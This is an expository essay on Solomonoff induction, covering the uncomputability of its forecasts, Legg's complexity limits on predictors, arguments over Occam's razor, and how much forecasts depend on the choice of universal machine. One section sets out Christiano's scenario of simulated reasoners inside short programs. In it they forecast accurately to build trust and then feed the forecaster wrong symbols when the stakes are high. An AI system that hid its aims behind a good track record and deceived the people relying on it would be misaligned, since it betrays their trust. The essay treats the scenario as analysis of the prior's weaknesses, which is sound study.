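A forecaster needs the probability that the next symbol is b after the string x, which is the ratio M(xb)/M(x). Our estimates of M(xb) and M(x) both rise as the calculation proceeds, so their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose we are estimating the toy machine's probability of a 0 after 0101, and only the program 10 has printed anything so far. Our estimate is 1/4 divided by 1/4, which is 1. When the copying program prints 0101, the estimate falls to 8/9. When a longer copying program prints 01010, the estimate rises to its final value of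 17/18.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no procedure can approximate the forecasts using lower bounds that only rise. Sterkenburg has given a shorter proof, based on Putnam's original argument, which begins by supposing that such a procedure exists.

1. Consider runs of 1s of every length, and calculate the lower bounds for another 1 after each of them, side by side. The sequence 111… is computable, so the forecasts converge to certainty on it. For some run, then, a lower bound must eventually exceed one half. Write down that run, followed by a 0.
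2. Look in the same way for a run of further 1s after which the probability of another 1 exceeds one half. This search also ends, because the string so far followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence too. Write down the new run and another 0.
3. Repeat this forever. The instructions form a program, so the whole sequence is computable. But it contains infinitely many 0s, each of which had a probability below one half when it came, so the forecasts don't converge on it.

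This contradicts the fact that the Solomonoff prior's forecasts converge on every computable sequence, so the supposed procedure can't exist. Unlike Putnam's recipe, the proof only requires confirming that certain probabilities are above one half, and lower bounds are enough for that.

The forecasts are only *limit-computable*. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and we never learn how close we are. A forecaster has to stop and announce a number. If she uses a program to decide when to stop, her predictor is computable, and Putnam's recipe constructs a sequence that it predicts badly.

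### Why stronger machines don't help

We could respond by counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. Solomonoff's predictor would then qualify, but it would no longer be optimal in this larger class. A machine with an *oracle*, a device that correctly answers whether any given program halts, can compute exactly what is limit-computable for an ordinary machine. It can therefore carry out Putnam's recipe against any limit-computable predictor, producing a limit-computable sequence on which that predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. A rival with the oracle gives every symbol of the sequence probability 1.

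Levin's approach fails here too. If we allow everything an oracle machine can approximate from below, the string probabilities again have a universal member, but the argument about runs of 1s shows that its forecasts fall outside the class. A stronger oracle could determine whether machines with the first oracle halt, and a still stronger one could do the same for machines with the second. Logicians call the resulting series of levels the *arithmetical hierarchy*. Sterkenburg concludes that both proofs work at every level, so no level contains a predictor that is optimal among all the predictors at that level.

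Solomonoff's predictor remains optimal among the predictors that correspond to semicomputable semimeasures, a group that includes it. But membership in this group depends on how well a machine can approximate the probabilities of whole strings, whereas prediction requires forecasts. Sterkenburg says the group hardly seems a natural description of the methods available to us.

### What the missing probability could mean

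The probabilities that the group's members assign can also add up to less than 1. The toy machine, for example, assigns 5/8 to an opening 0 and 1/4 to an opening 1, for a total of 7/8. Researchers have interpreted this gap in several ways, which lead to different forecasts.

The most literal reading of the gap is that the sequence may end. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains the gap as the chance that an interaction stops at a finite time. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this reading is always available, because any semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences. In that distribution, the probability of stopping right after x equals the amount missing at x. For the toy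 machine, this means a 1/8 chance that no symbol ever comes. Jarryd Martin and colleagues had earlier treated the gap as an agent's chance of dying.

Sterkenburg points out that this is in tension with advocates' claim that we can encode any prediction problem as a string of symbols. If so, we can encode the end of the data as well, and it shouldn't need a special place outside the string. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

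Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the gap as ignorance. The forecaster then has the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does, and a bet's value is its lowest expected payoff across the set. On the toy machine, the probability that the first symbol is 0 could be anything from 5/8 to 3/4. A ticket that pays £1 if the first symbol is 0 is worth 62.5p, and one that pays £1 if it is 1 is worth 25p. Together they are worth £1, more than the sum of their separate values, because one of them is certain to pay. If the gap is instead a chance that no symbol comes, the pair pays nothing in that case and is worth only 87.5p.

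A technical advantage of this approach is that a program can approximate the worst-case values from below for suitable non-negative payoffs. Under the death interpretation, such an approximation can fail when some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

On the toy machine, Solomonoff's rescaling would give an opening 0 a probability of 5/7. Wyeth and Hutter find no standard way to redistribute the lost probability, though they leave open the search for a philosophically justified one. Rescaling also loses the advantage Levin gained, because the rescaled probabilities of strings are only limit-computable. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts limit-computable probabilities should not simply use a mixture over all limit-computable measures.

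He regards the gap mainly as a formal necessity, and the reason for introducing it supports him. Levin's class must include semimeasures to have a universal member, whether or not sequences ever end. The interpretations came later, and the guarantees about prediction give no reason to prefer one over another.

### Powerful programs must be complex

Putnam's result leaves open how much of the ideal a program can capture. A short program might learn nearly every pattern of interest and fail only on contrived ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies predictors that name a single next symbol and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors on it. He allows unlimited data and computing time. He uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure both predictors and sequences, and his results hold up to constants that depend on the reference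 machine.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million patternless symbols and continues with 0s forever. But no simple predictor can learn *all* sequences up to a high complexity. For any predictor p, the recipe "always do the opposite of what p predicts" generates a sequence on which p is always wrong. This recipe needs only the program for p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, this sequence must be more complex than n, so p must have a complexity of about n or more.

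Legg also shows that a predictor can nearly reach this limit. Let h be the number of programs of length n or less that print symbols forever. A predictor that stores h can run all programs of these lengths until h of them have printed one more symbol than the data so far. Once the data are long enough, these are exactly the programs that print forever, and the predictor can use one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits. No general procedure can find h, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but not how to write it.

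A further theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. A program could search through all the proofs in a formal system for one establishing that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then print that predictor. The program would be short, because it needs only a fixed part and the number n, which takes roughly log n bits. If it found a proof for a large n, it would therefore be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor that can learn all those sequences has no short description. So, provided the system is consistent and its theorems on this subject are true, it contains no such proof for large n. Legg estimates that this limit applies from an n of around 1,000. He concludes that, beyond some point, the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

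The sequences behind these results are extremely hard to generate. Legg proves that one fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. Given n symbols, this predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, then predicts the next symbol using the first program, in a fixed order, that matches the data. A forecaster who cares only about sequences that a feasible process could generate can therefore use a simple program, though it needs an enormous amount of computing time, which Legg's assumptions don't limit.

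### No universal method, or the best compromise?

Sterkenburg concludes from these impossibility proofs that there is no universal method of prediction. A defender could reply that Solomonoff and Levin found the best available compromise between Putnam's two requirements. Their predictor is not computable, but a program can approximate it in the limit. Its pool contains more than the computable predictors, but not much more than it needs. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well say it fails both requirements, since a predictor that a program can only approximate is still not computable.

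The compromise is less artificial than his answer suggests. In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf made the same move from computable to semicomputable objects when he defined what it means for an infinite sequence to be random. Allowing semicomputable objects gave him a single test of randomness at least as strict as all the others. Later researchers made the same move to define how hard a sequence is to predict. But this precedent supports semicomputability as a tool for classifying sequences, and a randomness test has no deadline. A forecaster has to announce her prediction before the next symbol arrives, and at that point the approximations from below give her no advantage.

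If we stop requiring the ideal to be a possible method, we can replace the compromise with a simpler alternative, the mixture over all computable measures. This mixture has the same kind of guarantee against every computable predictor, and its probabilities add up to 1. Sterkenburg also finds its assumption about the source of the data more natural. The main reason for preferring Levin's version was that it seemed to belong to its own pool of methods, but it doesn't belong to that pool when used as a predictor.

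Sterkenburg is therefore right about methods, but an ideal doesn't have to be one of the competitors that we judge by it. The standard "do about as well as every computable predictor, whatever the data" is not empty, because by Putnam's argument every predictor that anyone could run violates it. But a standard that all usable methods fail can't rank them any better than one they all meet. We could rank them by the greatest complexity n up to which they learn every sequence, but a predictor's own complexity limits n. A forecaster with a short program must therefore leave out some simple patterns, and the standard gives her no basis for choosing which.

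## Is the preference for simplicity a principle of the theory or a by-product?

The Solomonoff prior ranks patterns by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Its advocates connect this ranking with *Occam's razor*, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Many people accept the razor because simple hypotheses are easier to work with. A stronger version of the principle is that preferring simple hypotheses makes us more likely to reach the truth, and some writers have suggested that Solomonoff's theory proves this.

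### The argument from reliability

Sterkenburg reconstructs the proof in two steps. The first is that Solomonoff's predictor favours continuations that keep the whole sequence compressible. For example, after 0101 the toy machine strongly favours a 0, because its two-bit program still prints 01010, while the shortest program for 01011 has six bits. The philosophers Ortner and Leitgeb, whom Sterkenburg quotes, call this kind of behaviour "evidently an implementation of Occam's razor".

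The second step is Solomonoff's 1978 proof that the predictor is reliable whenever the data come from a semicomputable source. Semicomputability is such a mild condition that advocates take the proof to cover essentially every case, and they conclude that predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable. Li and Vitányi made a similar claim in the 2008 edition of their textbook, writing that compression is "almost always the best strategy" in prediction methods like Solomonoff's.

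Sterkenburg replies that the proof of reliability doesn't use simplicity. It relies only on domination, and a mixture dominates its members whatever positive weights they have. Suppose Ann gives the alternating sequence 010101… a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and gives 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to some hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to write down. Bob swaps these two weights. If the data alternate, Ann's regret against the alternating hypothesis is at most 10 bits and Bob's is at most 1,000, but both converge. If the data come from the complicated hypothesis, the bounds are reversed, and both still converge.

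So Ann's preference leads her to the truth sooner when the source is simple and later when it is complicated. It would lead her there sooner in general only if simple sources were more common, and the theorem doesn't address whether they are. Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all", since in his restatement the argument shows that predictors which assume a semicomputable source are reliable when the source is semicomputable.

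### Writing the same predictors without short programs

The first step of the argument also has a problem. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2013 that universal machines and mixtures are equivalent. Sterkenburg calls this result a *representation theorem* because it shows that the same predictors can be written either in terms of program lengths or using only a list of hypotheses with positive weights.

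He later generalized the theorem so that the tosses need not be fair. The toy machine shows why this matters.

| Input begins with | What the machine does | Chance with a fair coin | Chance with a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | copies the rest of its input | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | prints 010101… | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 110 | prints 000000… | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 111 | prints nothing | 0.125 | 0.729 |

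With the biased coin, the three-bit input 111 is about seven times as probable as the one-bit input 0, so a shorter input no longer means a greater weight. Changing the coin changes the predictions of this one machine, but the set of predictors obtained from all universal machines stays the same. For any universal machine fed fair tosses, some other universal machine gives the same probabilities when fed biased ones. The set also stays the same if we replace the fair coin with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, as long as we exclude machines whose codes would have probability zero.

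Sterkenburg points out that we can describe any predictor as preferring short descriptions, which weakens a defender's appeal to the fair-coin version. For any assignment of probabilities to strings, there is a code in which probable strings have short descriptions. Laplace's rule gives 1111 a probability of 1/5 and 0101 a probability of 1/30, so in the matching code these strings take about 2.3 and 4.9 bits. By that standard, Laplace's rule also prefers simplicity, with 1111 counting as much simpler than 0101. The preference distinguishes Solomonoff's predictors from others only if we have an independent reason to count one code's short descriptions as the simple ones.

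### What an infinite list forces

Some preference among hypotheses is unavoidable, however. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the hypotheses on an infinite list can't all have equal weight, because infinitely many equal positive weights add up to infinity and infinitely many zeros add up to zero. Since the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above. Similarly, for any hypothesis with positive weight, only finitely many others can weigh as much.

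This already imposes a weak preference for simplicity. There are only finitely many programs up to any given length, so under any weights, the total weight of the hypotheses that need more than n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows. But the shrinking may start far beyond any length that matters. A forecaster could rank the hypotheses that need up to a million bits from most to least complex, then rank those that need between one and two million bits the same way, and so on. If she gives the hypothesis in place i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the weights add up to 1. She then prefers the more complex hypothesis in every comparison she is likely to make.

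The forecaster has less freedom if a program must be able to calculate her weights. The weights can be drawn as the lengths of segments that divide a line of length 1. A binary address of about 10 bits picks out a segment of length 1/1024, so a program that contains this address and a description of the weights can find the hypothesis. If describing the weights takes 200 bits, every hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024 or more has a program of little more than 210 bits. She can still give the most weight to a hypothesis whose shortest program is a million bits long, but only if her weights take about a million bits to describe.

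Levin's version of the theory goes further and produces a preference for short programs even if the forecaster doesn't build one in. Rathmanner and Hutter define a mixture that gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. This mixture is itself a semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears somewhere on the list of a forecaster who arranged the semicomputable semimeasures in an arbitrary computable order. If its weight there is 2⁻³⁰⁰, her regret against it is at most 300 bits. Her regret against a hypothesis with a 50-bit program is then at most 300 + 50 = 350 bits, even if that hypothesis's position on her list gives it a weight of only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

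A forecaster who mixes all the semicomputable semimeasures with arbitrary weights therefore includes those that favor simplicity, and to that extent the preference is a by-product. But the simplicity-weighted mixture also includes her mixture, so the probabilities the two assign to a string never differ by more than a fixed factor. That factor can be enormous, and over a finite run of data it may matter more than anything else.

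### Learning from fit alone

The need for a ranking can also be shown without adding up weights. In *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) consider a reasoner who refuses to rank theories before she sees any data. She has unlimited memory and computing power, so a lack of either can't explain her failures.

In Gilboa and Samuelson's model, a reasoner predicts the next symbol in each round and earns 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. She aims to maximize her long-run average earnings. To make a prediction, she selects one theory, which is a rule that predicts the next symbol from the data so far. Gilboa and Samuelson call a criterion for selecting theories *objective* if it depends only on the probabilities the theories assigned to past data, and *subjective* if it doesn't depend on the data at all.

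For example, the rule 2ⁿ⁻¹ fits the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and predicts 16 next. A polynomial of degree four also fits perfectly but predicts 7. We can't choose between them by fit, but we can by judging the first rule simpler. That judgement counts as subjective because anyone could have made it before seeing the numbers.

Their basic result uses these assumptions:

- The source is deterministic and belongs to the set of theories the reasoner considers.
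- The theories in this set fit on a list.
- Whatever the data so far, some theory in the set fits them perfectly.
- If theories that predict 0 and theories that predict 1 tie for the best fit, she is equally likely to choose from either group.

A reasoner who ranks theories by fit alone scores 1/2 on average, no better than guessing. After any data, some theories that fit perfectly predict a 0 next and others predict a 1. The true theory is always among those that fit perfectly, but even if she picks it in one round, she has no reason to keep it in the next.

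Now suppose that she breaks ties with a subjective ranking in which only finitely many theories are level with or above any given one. Her average then approaches 1, whatever the source. Every error refutes the theory she was using, and she never uses a theory ranked below the truth, so she can make only finitely many errors. Any ranking that meets this condition works. The condition has the same form as the constraint on weights, and Gilboa and Samuelson note that a prior with positive weights provides a suitable ranking.

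Some rankings of theories do fail. Gilboa and Samuelson describe a reasoner who prefers theories that predict a 1 in the first round, then among those prefers theories that predict a 1 in the second round, and so on. If the data are all 0s, she predicts a 1 every time and is always wrong. Infinitely many theories rank above the true one, so she never reaches it.

She can also succeed by choosing at random among the unrefuted theories, with probabilities proportional to fixed positive weights, if she keeps each theory until the data refute it. She must eventually pick the true theory, and then she never drops it. Gilboa and Samuelson count this loyalty to the current theory as a subjective consideration, since the data don't determine which theory she picked earlier.

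Relying on fit is more dangerous when the data are noisy. Suppose each symbol has a 10 per cent chance of differing from the true theory's prediction. After 1,000 rounds, the true theory has been right about 900 times, but some other theory has been right all 1,000 times. A reasoner who insists on the best fit rejects the true theory and moves from one theory that fits by chance to another. Statisticians call this mistake *overfitting*.

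To avoid it, she has to accept a fit of slightly under 90 per cent and use her ranking to choose among the theories that reach this standard. She must also require that a theory has met the standard consistently, because otherwise she could rotate among bad theories, each improving its record while she uses another. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that with the right settings her average comes as close as she likes to 0.9, the best possible here. Consistency is not enough without the ranking, because there is always a theory that has been right in every round so far.

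The ranking can be effective even when it has very little influence. In one version, the reasoner scores a theory by its average log-likelihood, a measure of fit, minus a small number α times its complexity, where "complexity" can be any numbering that gives each number to only finitely many theories. If each theory's average fit converges, the reasoner's average approaches 0.9 as α approaches zero, but falls to 1/2 when α is exactly zero.

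The figure of 1/2 depends on the assumption about ties. Gilboa and Samuelson say that with a weaker assumption, ranking by fit could earn more than 1/2 on some sources, but only by earning less on others. The ranking's success is also a long-run result. If the true theory is in millionth place, the reasoner may make 999,999 errors before she reaches it. By Leike's bound on errors, a mixture with a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)) on the theory in place i would make at most 39 errors on the same data. Spreading weight across the theories thus makes their order matter much less, though a theory near the top still takes fewer errors to learn.

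The model supports ranking the theories in advance, with only finitely many at or above any one of them. A reasoner could violate this principle. Solomonoff's weights satisfy it, but so do countless rankings that have nothing to do with simplicity. Gilboa and Samuelson are "especially intrigued" by simplicity as a source of rankings, but add that what counts as simple depends on the language we use.

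### The case for short programs

Rathmanner and Hutter offer several defences of the short-program weights that don't rest on reliability. They present the weights as reconciling William of Occam with the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations. Every hypothesis gets a positive weight, following Epicurus, and simpler ones get more, following Occam. They call the resulting prior "both intuitively satisfying and completely objective". However, giving every hypothesis a positive weight is enough for the regret bound. It also forces the weights to decline along the list, so Occam's principle contributes only the order in which they decline.

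They also try to derive that order from indifference. The toy machine has 32 possible five-bit inputs, which we treat as equally likely. Eight of them begin with 10 and make the machine print 010101…, so this hypothesis gets a weight of 8/32, or 1/4. Four begin with 110 and make it print only zeros, so that hypothesis gets 1/8. In general, there are 2^(ℓ−k) ways to pad a k-bit program to ℓ bits, so shorter programs get more weight even though we favoured no input over any other. Rathmanner and Hutter say one can see this as "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

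But the argument applies indifference to inputs, not to hypotheses. It counts the alternating hypothesis eight times and the all-zeros hypothesis four times, whereas indifference between the two hypotheses would give them the same weight. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves show how much can depend on what we treat as equally likely. If we draw 1,000 balls from an urn and treat every possible number of black balls as equally likely, the chance of exactly 500 is 1/1001. If we instead treat every sequence of draws as equally likely, that chance is about 1/40, and the chance that all the balls are black is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They use this example to criticize indifference, and maintain that their own prior largely escapes the problem. Sterkenburg's generalized theorem also counts against the derivation, because it shows that inputs that are not equally likely can yield the same predictors.

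They also appeal to the structure of the world. According to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible data set. Rathmanner and Hutter object that this average treats random and structured data as equally likely, which seems absurd in a world that is "massively structured". That is a sensible reason to expect patterns, but our evidence that the world has structure comes from the past, so using it to justify induction would be circular, a charge they report against a similar assumption by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Structure also doesn't favour short programs in particular, since a mixture with other positive weights would eventually learn the same patterns.

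Rathmanner and Hutter's most practical argument concerns hypotheses that people invent after seeing the data. A hypothesis that simply stores 1,000 patternless symbols gives them probability 1, where a fair coin gives them 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it has a 1,000-bit advantage over the coin. But its program has to contain all 1,000 symbols, which lowers its weight enough to roughly cancel that advantage. They compare such hypotheses to the epicycles that astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre. Copernicus's model needed less ad hoc adjustment, so it would have had a larger weight.

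This protection doesn't come mainly from simplicity either. Under any weighting, the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses that store 1000-bit strings have an average weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a forecaster can give much more weight than that to only a small fraction of them. If she weights by program length, she favors the hypotheses whose strings have short programs, which seems a better choice than most. Someone who expected a different kind of regularity could favor strings with that regularity instead.

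These objections still allow a more modest defence of the prior. A forecaster has to rank the hypotheses somehow, and program length lets her do so without deciding individually which ones to favour. The argument about binary addresses also shows that no easily described computable weighting could rank very complex hypotheses near the top. These are reasons to favour short programs as a convention, but they don't show that simple hypotheses are true more often. The convention also still depends on the choice of programming language.

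### Reasoners inside short programs

In a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano described a consequence of the convention that its advocates didn't choose. The prior ignores how long a program runs and what happens while it runs. So a short program could specify simple laws of physics and simulate a universe long enough for intelligent beings to evolve in it. The program would also need a rule for reading a string of symbols from some location in that universe.

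The inhabitants might work out that forecasters elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior. If they controlled the location the program reads, they could influence those forecasts. At first they would reproduce a forecaster's data accurately, so their program kept its weight. Then, when a forecast mattered to them, they would print whatever symbol served their purposes.

This plan works only if their program has a substantial share of the weight by then. A straightforward hypothesis about our own universe would not necessarily have far more, because it has to specify both the laws of physics and where in our universe the forecaster's data come from, and the location could take many bits. Christiano argued that the inhabitants' program might need fewer bits for this, because they could concentrate on the data streams that influence important decisions. Nobody can calculate the relevant program lengths,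 so whether such programs would outweigh the straightforward hypothesis is unsettled. The argument shows that a rule favouring simple laws also favours anything those laws can produce, including minds with their own aims.

The regret bound limits one kind of damage, the forecaster's log loss. Suppose the honest hypothesis predicts every symbol with certainty and has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, while the inhabited program has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁹⁰. Ignoring all other hypotheses, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the inhabited program as long as both predict correctly. When the inhabited program first prints a wrong symbol, the mixture gives the right one a probability of 1/1025, so the forecaster loses about 10 bits. The inhabited program then drops out of the mixture permanently.

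Other inhabited programs may intervene later, but however many there are, Sterkenburg's version of the bound limits the forecaster's total regret against the honest hypothesis to 500 bits. The mixture can therefore give the right symbol a probability of one half or less in at most 500 rounds. A group of inhabited programs could make smaller interventions by putting only half its total weight behind the wrong symbol each time. It would then lose half its weight with each intervention, so a group that started with a 10-bit lead over the honest hypothesis would be level with it after ten interventions.

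Since the bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, the inhabitants can wait a billion rounds before causing one. A long record of accurate forecasts gives no protection, because two programs that have made the same forecasts so far fit that record equally well. The bound also measures losses in bits, so 10 bits lost on a trivial symbol count the same as 10 bits lost on a forecast on which someone has staked a fortune. The inhabitants could therefore do great harm while adding little log loss, if they caused errors only in important forecasts.

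Weights based on something other than length might give these programs less influence, and the regret bound would still hold. If the honest hypothesis had begun with a weight of 2⁻⁵, the forecaster could never have lost more than 5 bits to the inhabitants of other programs. But she would have had to pick out that hypothesis before seeing any data.

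## How much depends on the choice of programming language?

A hypothesis that takes 500 bits to write in one programming language may take only 5 in another, so a forecaster who weights hypotheses by program length still has to choose a language. Defenders usually cite the *invariance theorem* to argue that the choice hardly matters. Solomonoff hinted at this theorem in 1964, and Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin stated it independently later in the decade.

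### The invariance theorem

The theorem is that, for any two reference machines U and V, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string on U differs from its complexity on V by at most c bits, where c depends on the machines but not on the string.

The proof uses the fact that each machine can imitate the other. Suppose U behaves like V after reading a certain 300-bit code, and V's shortest program for some string has 1,000 bits. U prints the same string when given the code followed by that program, so it needs at most 1,300 bits. The same code works for every string, so complexity on U is never more than 300 bits above complexity on V. If V can imitate U with a 200-bit code, then complexity on V is never more than 200 bits above complexity on U, so c is at most 300.

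*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python. An interpreter for either language can be written in the other, so the shortest programs for any string in the two languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount. The notes also describe a universal machine for which this result, the invariance theorem, fails. The machine accepts a program only as a row of 1s whose length is the program's number in a list, so a 20-bit program becomes a row of more than a million 1s. The theorem's proof requires a universal machine that can read other machines' programs unaltered.

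### Which comes first, the machine or the string?

For fixed U and V, the choice between them matters less as strings get longer, and Kolmogorov called its effect "disappearingly small". A patternless string of a million symbols has a complexity of about a million bits on either machine, and a difference of 300 bits is 0.03 per cent of that.

But we could also fix the string first and then choose the machine. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller starts with a natural-looking machine and a string of a million coin tosses. The machine almost certainly has no short program for this string, and gives it a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He then defines a second machine, which prints the million tosses if its input begins with 0, and passes the rest of the input to the first machine if it begins with 1. The second machine is universal, and no string's shortest program is more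 than one bit longer on it than on the first. Yet on the second machine, the million tosses have a one-bit program and a probability above one half.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the constant for these two machines is about a million bits. Each pair of machines has its own constant, and these constants have no upper bound. For any given string, we can therefore choose two machines that give it complexities as far apart as we like.

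In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asks, "Is complexity objective?", puzzled that a formal version of Occam's razor has a free parameter, the universal machine. The invariance theorem suggests that it partly is. The complexity of a single finite string depends on the machine, and changing machines can reverse which of two strings is simpler, whereas changing from miles to kilometres never reverses which of two roads is longer. But the rate at which an infinite sequence's complexity grows is the same on every machine. The first t symbols of 111… never need many more than log₂ t bits, enough to specify t, while the first t symbols of a patternless sequence need about t bits.

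### A thousand ones

Suppose we have seen 1,000 ones, and two programs fit them.

| Program | Length on machine A | Length on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| "all ones" | 10 bits | 25 bits |
| "1,000 ones, then zeros" | 25 bits | 10 bits |

Both programs predicted all thousand observed symbols with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. On machine A, the odds are 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻²⁵, or 32,768 to 1, in favour of "all ones". On machine B, they are 32,768 to 1 against it. Ignoring all other programs, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is about 0.99997 for A's user and about 0.00003 for B's user.

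Each program's length changes by only 15 bits, but the odds change by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, because one program gets longer and the other gets shorter. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same kind of factor, 4ᶜ, as the most that changing machines can alter a hypothesis's weight. The paper shows that if a predictor is trained on one machine's mixture and tested on data drawn from another's, its performance guarantee keeps the same form, but with the training error multiplied by 4ᶜ. If c is 15 bits, that factor is also about a billion.

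The next symbol rules out one of these two programs. If it is a 1, B's user loses 15 bits and then agrees with A's user, and if it is a 0, A's user loses 15 bits instead. But we could have put the switch to zeros after a million symbols instead of a thousand, so for any run of ones, however long, some machine's user still expects a 0. No single machine's user can keep expecting a 0 forever if the ones continue. On machine B, "all ones" has a weight of 2⁻²⁵, so by the regret bound, B's user can give the next 1 a probability of one half or less at most 25 times.

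This example is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 puzzle. He called a thing *grue* if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Let 1 stand for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, and suppose that we have examined 1,000 emeralds, all green. "All ones" then means that all emeralds are green, "1,000 ones, then zeros" means that they are all grue, and the evidence fits both hypotheses perfectly.

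Goodman argued that "green" isn't simpler just because the definition of "grue" mentions observation, since which definition mentions it depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if observed, otherwise bleen". Machines A and B can have the same symmetry. We can make B from A by flipping every output symbol after the thousandth, and we can make A from B in the same way.

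In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth calls machines like B "gruesome". In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but a language with different basic operations could make the second program shorter. He concludes that without a principled reason to prefer a natural machine, Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to predict green rather than grue. Sterkenburg similarly observes that choosing any prior settles "by stipulation" Goodman's question of which patterns to extend.

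Even requiring everyone to use machine A would not solve the problem because, as Neth points out, forecasts also depend on how we encode the world as symbols. If 1 stood for a grue emerald instead of a green one, A's user would predict grue emeralds.

### When do two Solomonoff priors agree?

Defenders can reply that these disagreements fade as data accumulate. The regret bound keeps the total log losses of two Solomonoff predictors within a fixed number of bits of each other on any sequence, but it doesn't guarantee that their forecasts for the next symbol converge.

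If the data come from a computable source, both predictors' probabilities converge to the source's with probability 1, by Bayesian consistency, and therefore to each other. The source can be a program that prints a single sequence, so the users of A and B will eventually agree on whether emeralds are green or grue.

Neth describes a form of convergence that doesn't require a computable source. He rescales the Solomonoff priors so that their probabilities add up to 1. Each prior then dominates the other, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, A's user and B's user both assign probability 1 to eventually agreeing with each other.

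The exceptions include the sequence that Hutter and Muchnik constructed. Sterkenburg mixes a specially designed semimeasure into one predictor to get a second whose forecasts never converge to the first's on this sequence. At infinitely many places in the sequence, the semimeasure correctly predicts the next symbol with certainty, while the first predictor's probability for that symbol stays below some fixed value less than 1. The semimeasure also keeps enough weight in the mixture at those places to keep the two predictors' forecasts at least a fixed distance apart. Since their total losses can differ only by a bounded amount, the second predictor must lose elsewhere most of what it gains at those places.

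Carnap's methods agree in a stronger sense. They include a family of rules that generalize Laplace's. After m ones and n zeros, these rules give another 1 the probability (m + k)/(m + n + 2k), where k is a positive number that the forecaster chooses. Laplace's rule has k = 1. On every sequence, any two of these rules converge to each other at a rate we can calculate. After any 1,000 symbols, for example, the rules with k = 1 and k = 5 differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. For predictors based on two different universal machines, there may be no number of symbols that guarantees such close agreement on every sequence.

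*Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts this limitation and counts as the theory's predictions only those that hold for every universal machine. For example, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s grows. But on this view the theory does not predict that another 1 is likely after 1,000 ones, since machine B's user denies it. The theory then makes predictions about infinite sequences but gives no particular forecast from the data anyone actually has. Even the long-run agreement may disappear when people replace the Solomonoff priors with computable approximations, as Neth argues.

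### The search for a natural machine

If some machine were the right one, the theory would give definite forecasts from finite data. Choosing the simplest universal machine doesn't settle the matter, because measuring a machine's simplicity requires a language in which to describe it. Leike considers requiring that a candidate and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short code, but he objects that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. For example, one of Müller's two machines looks natural and the other stores a million tosses, and the requirement excludes whichever one we don't use as the reference.

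Rathmanner and Hutter suggest treating the choice of machine as a choice of how to encode other machines, because it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural. This may help our intuitions, but Goodman's puzzle is about whether to trust such intuitions. Hutter has also argued that the short-program weights, 2^(−K), are optimal. Sterkenburg answers that K itself depends on the choice of machine, and that any Solomonoff prior can be written with weights that are optimal in Hutter's sense.

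Müller tried to derive weights for universal machines from how easily they simulate one another. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. A universal machine that has read some random bits behaves like another machine, so feeding it more random bits produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each universal machine, those shares would give natural machines more weight without anyone choosing a starting point.

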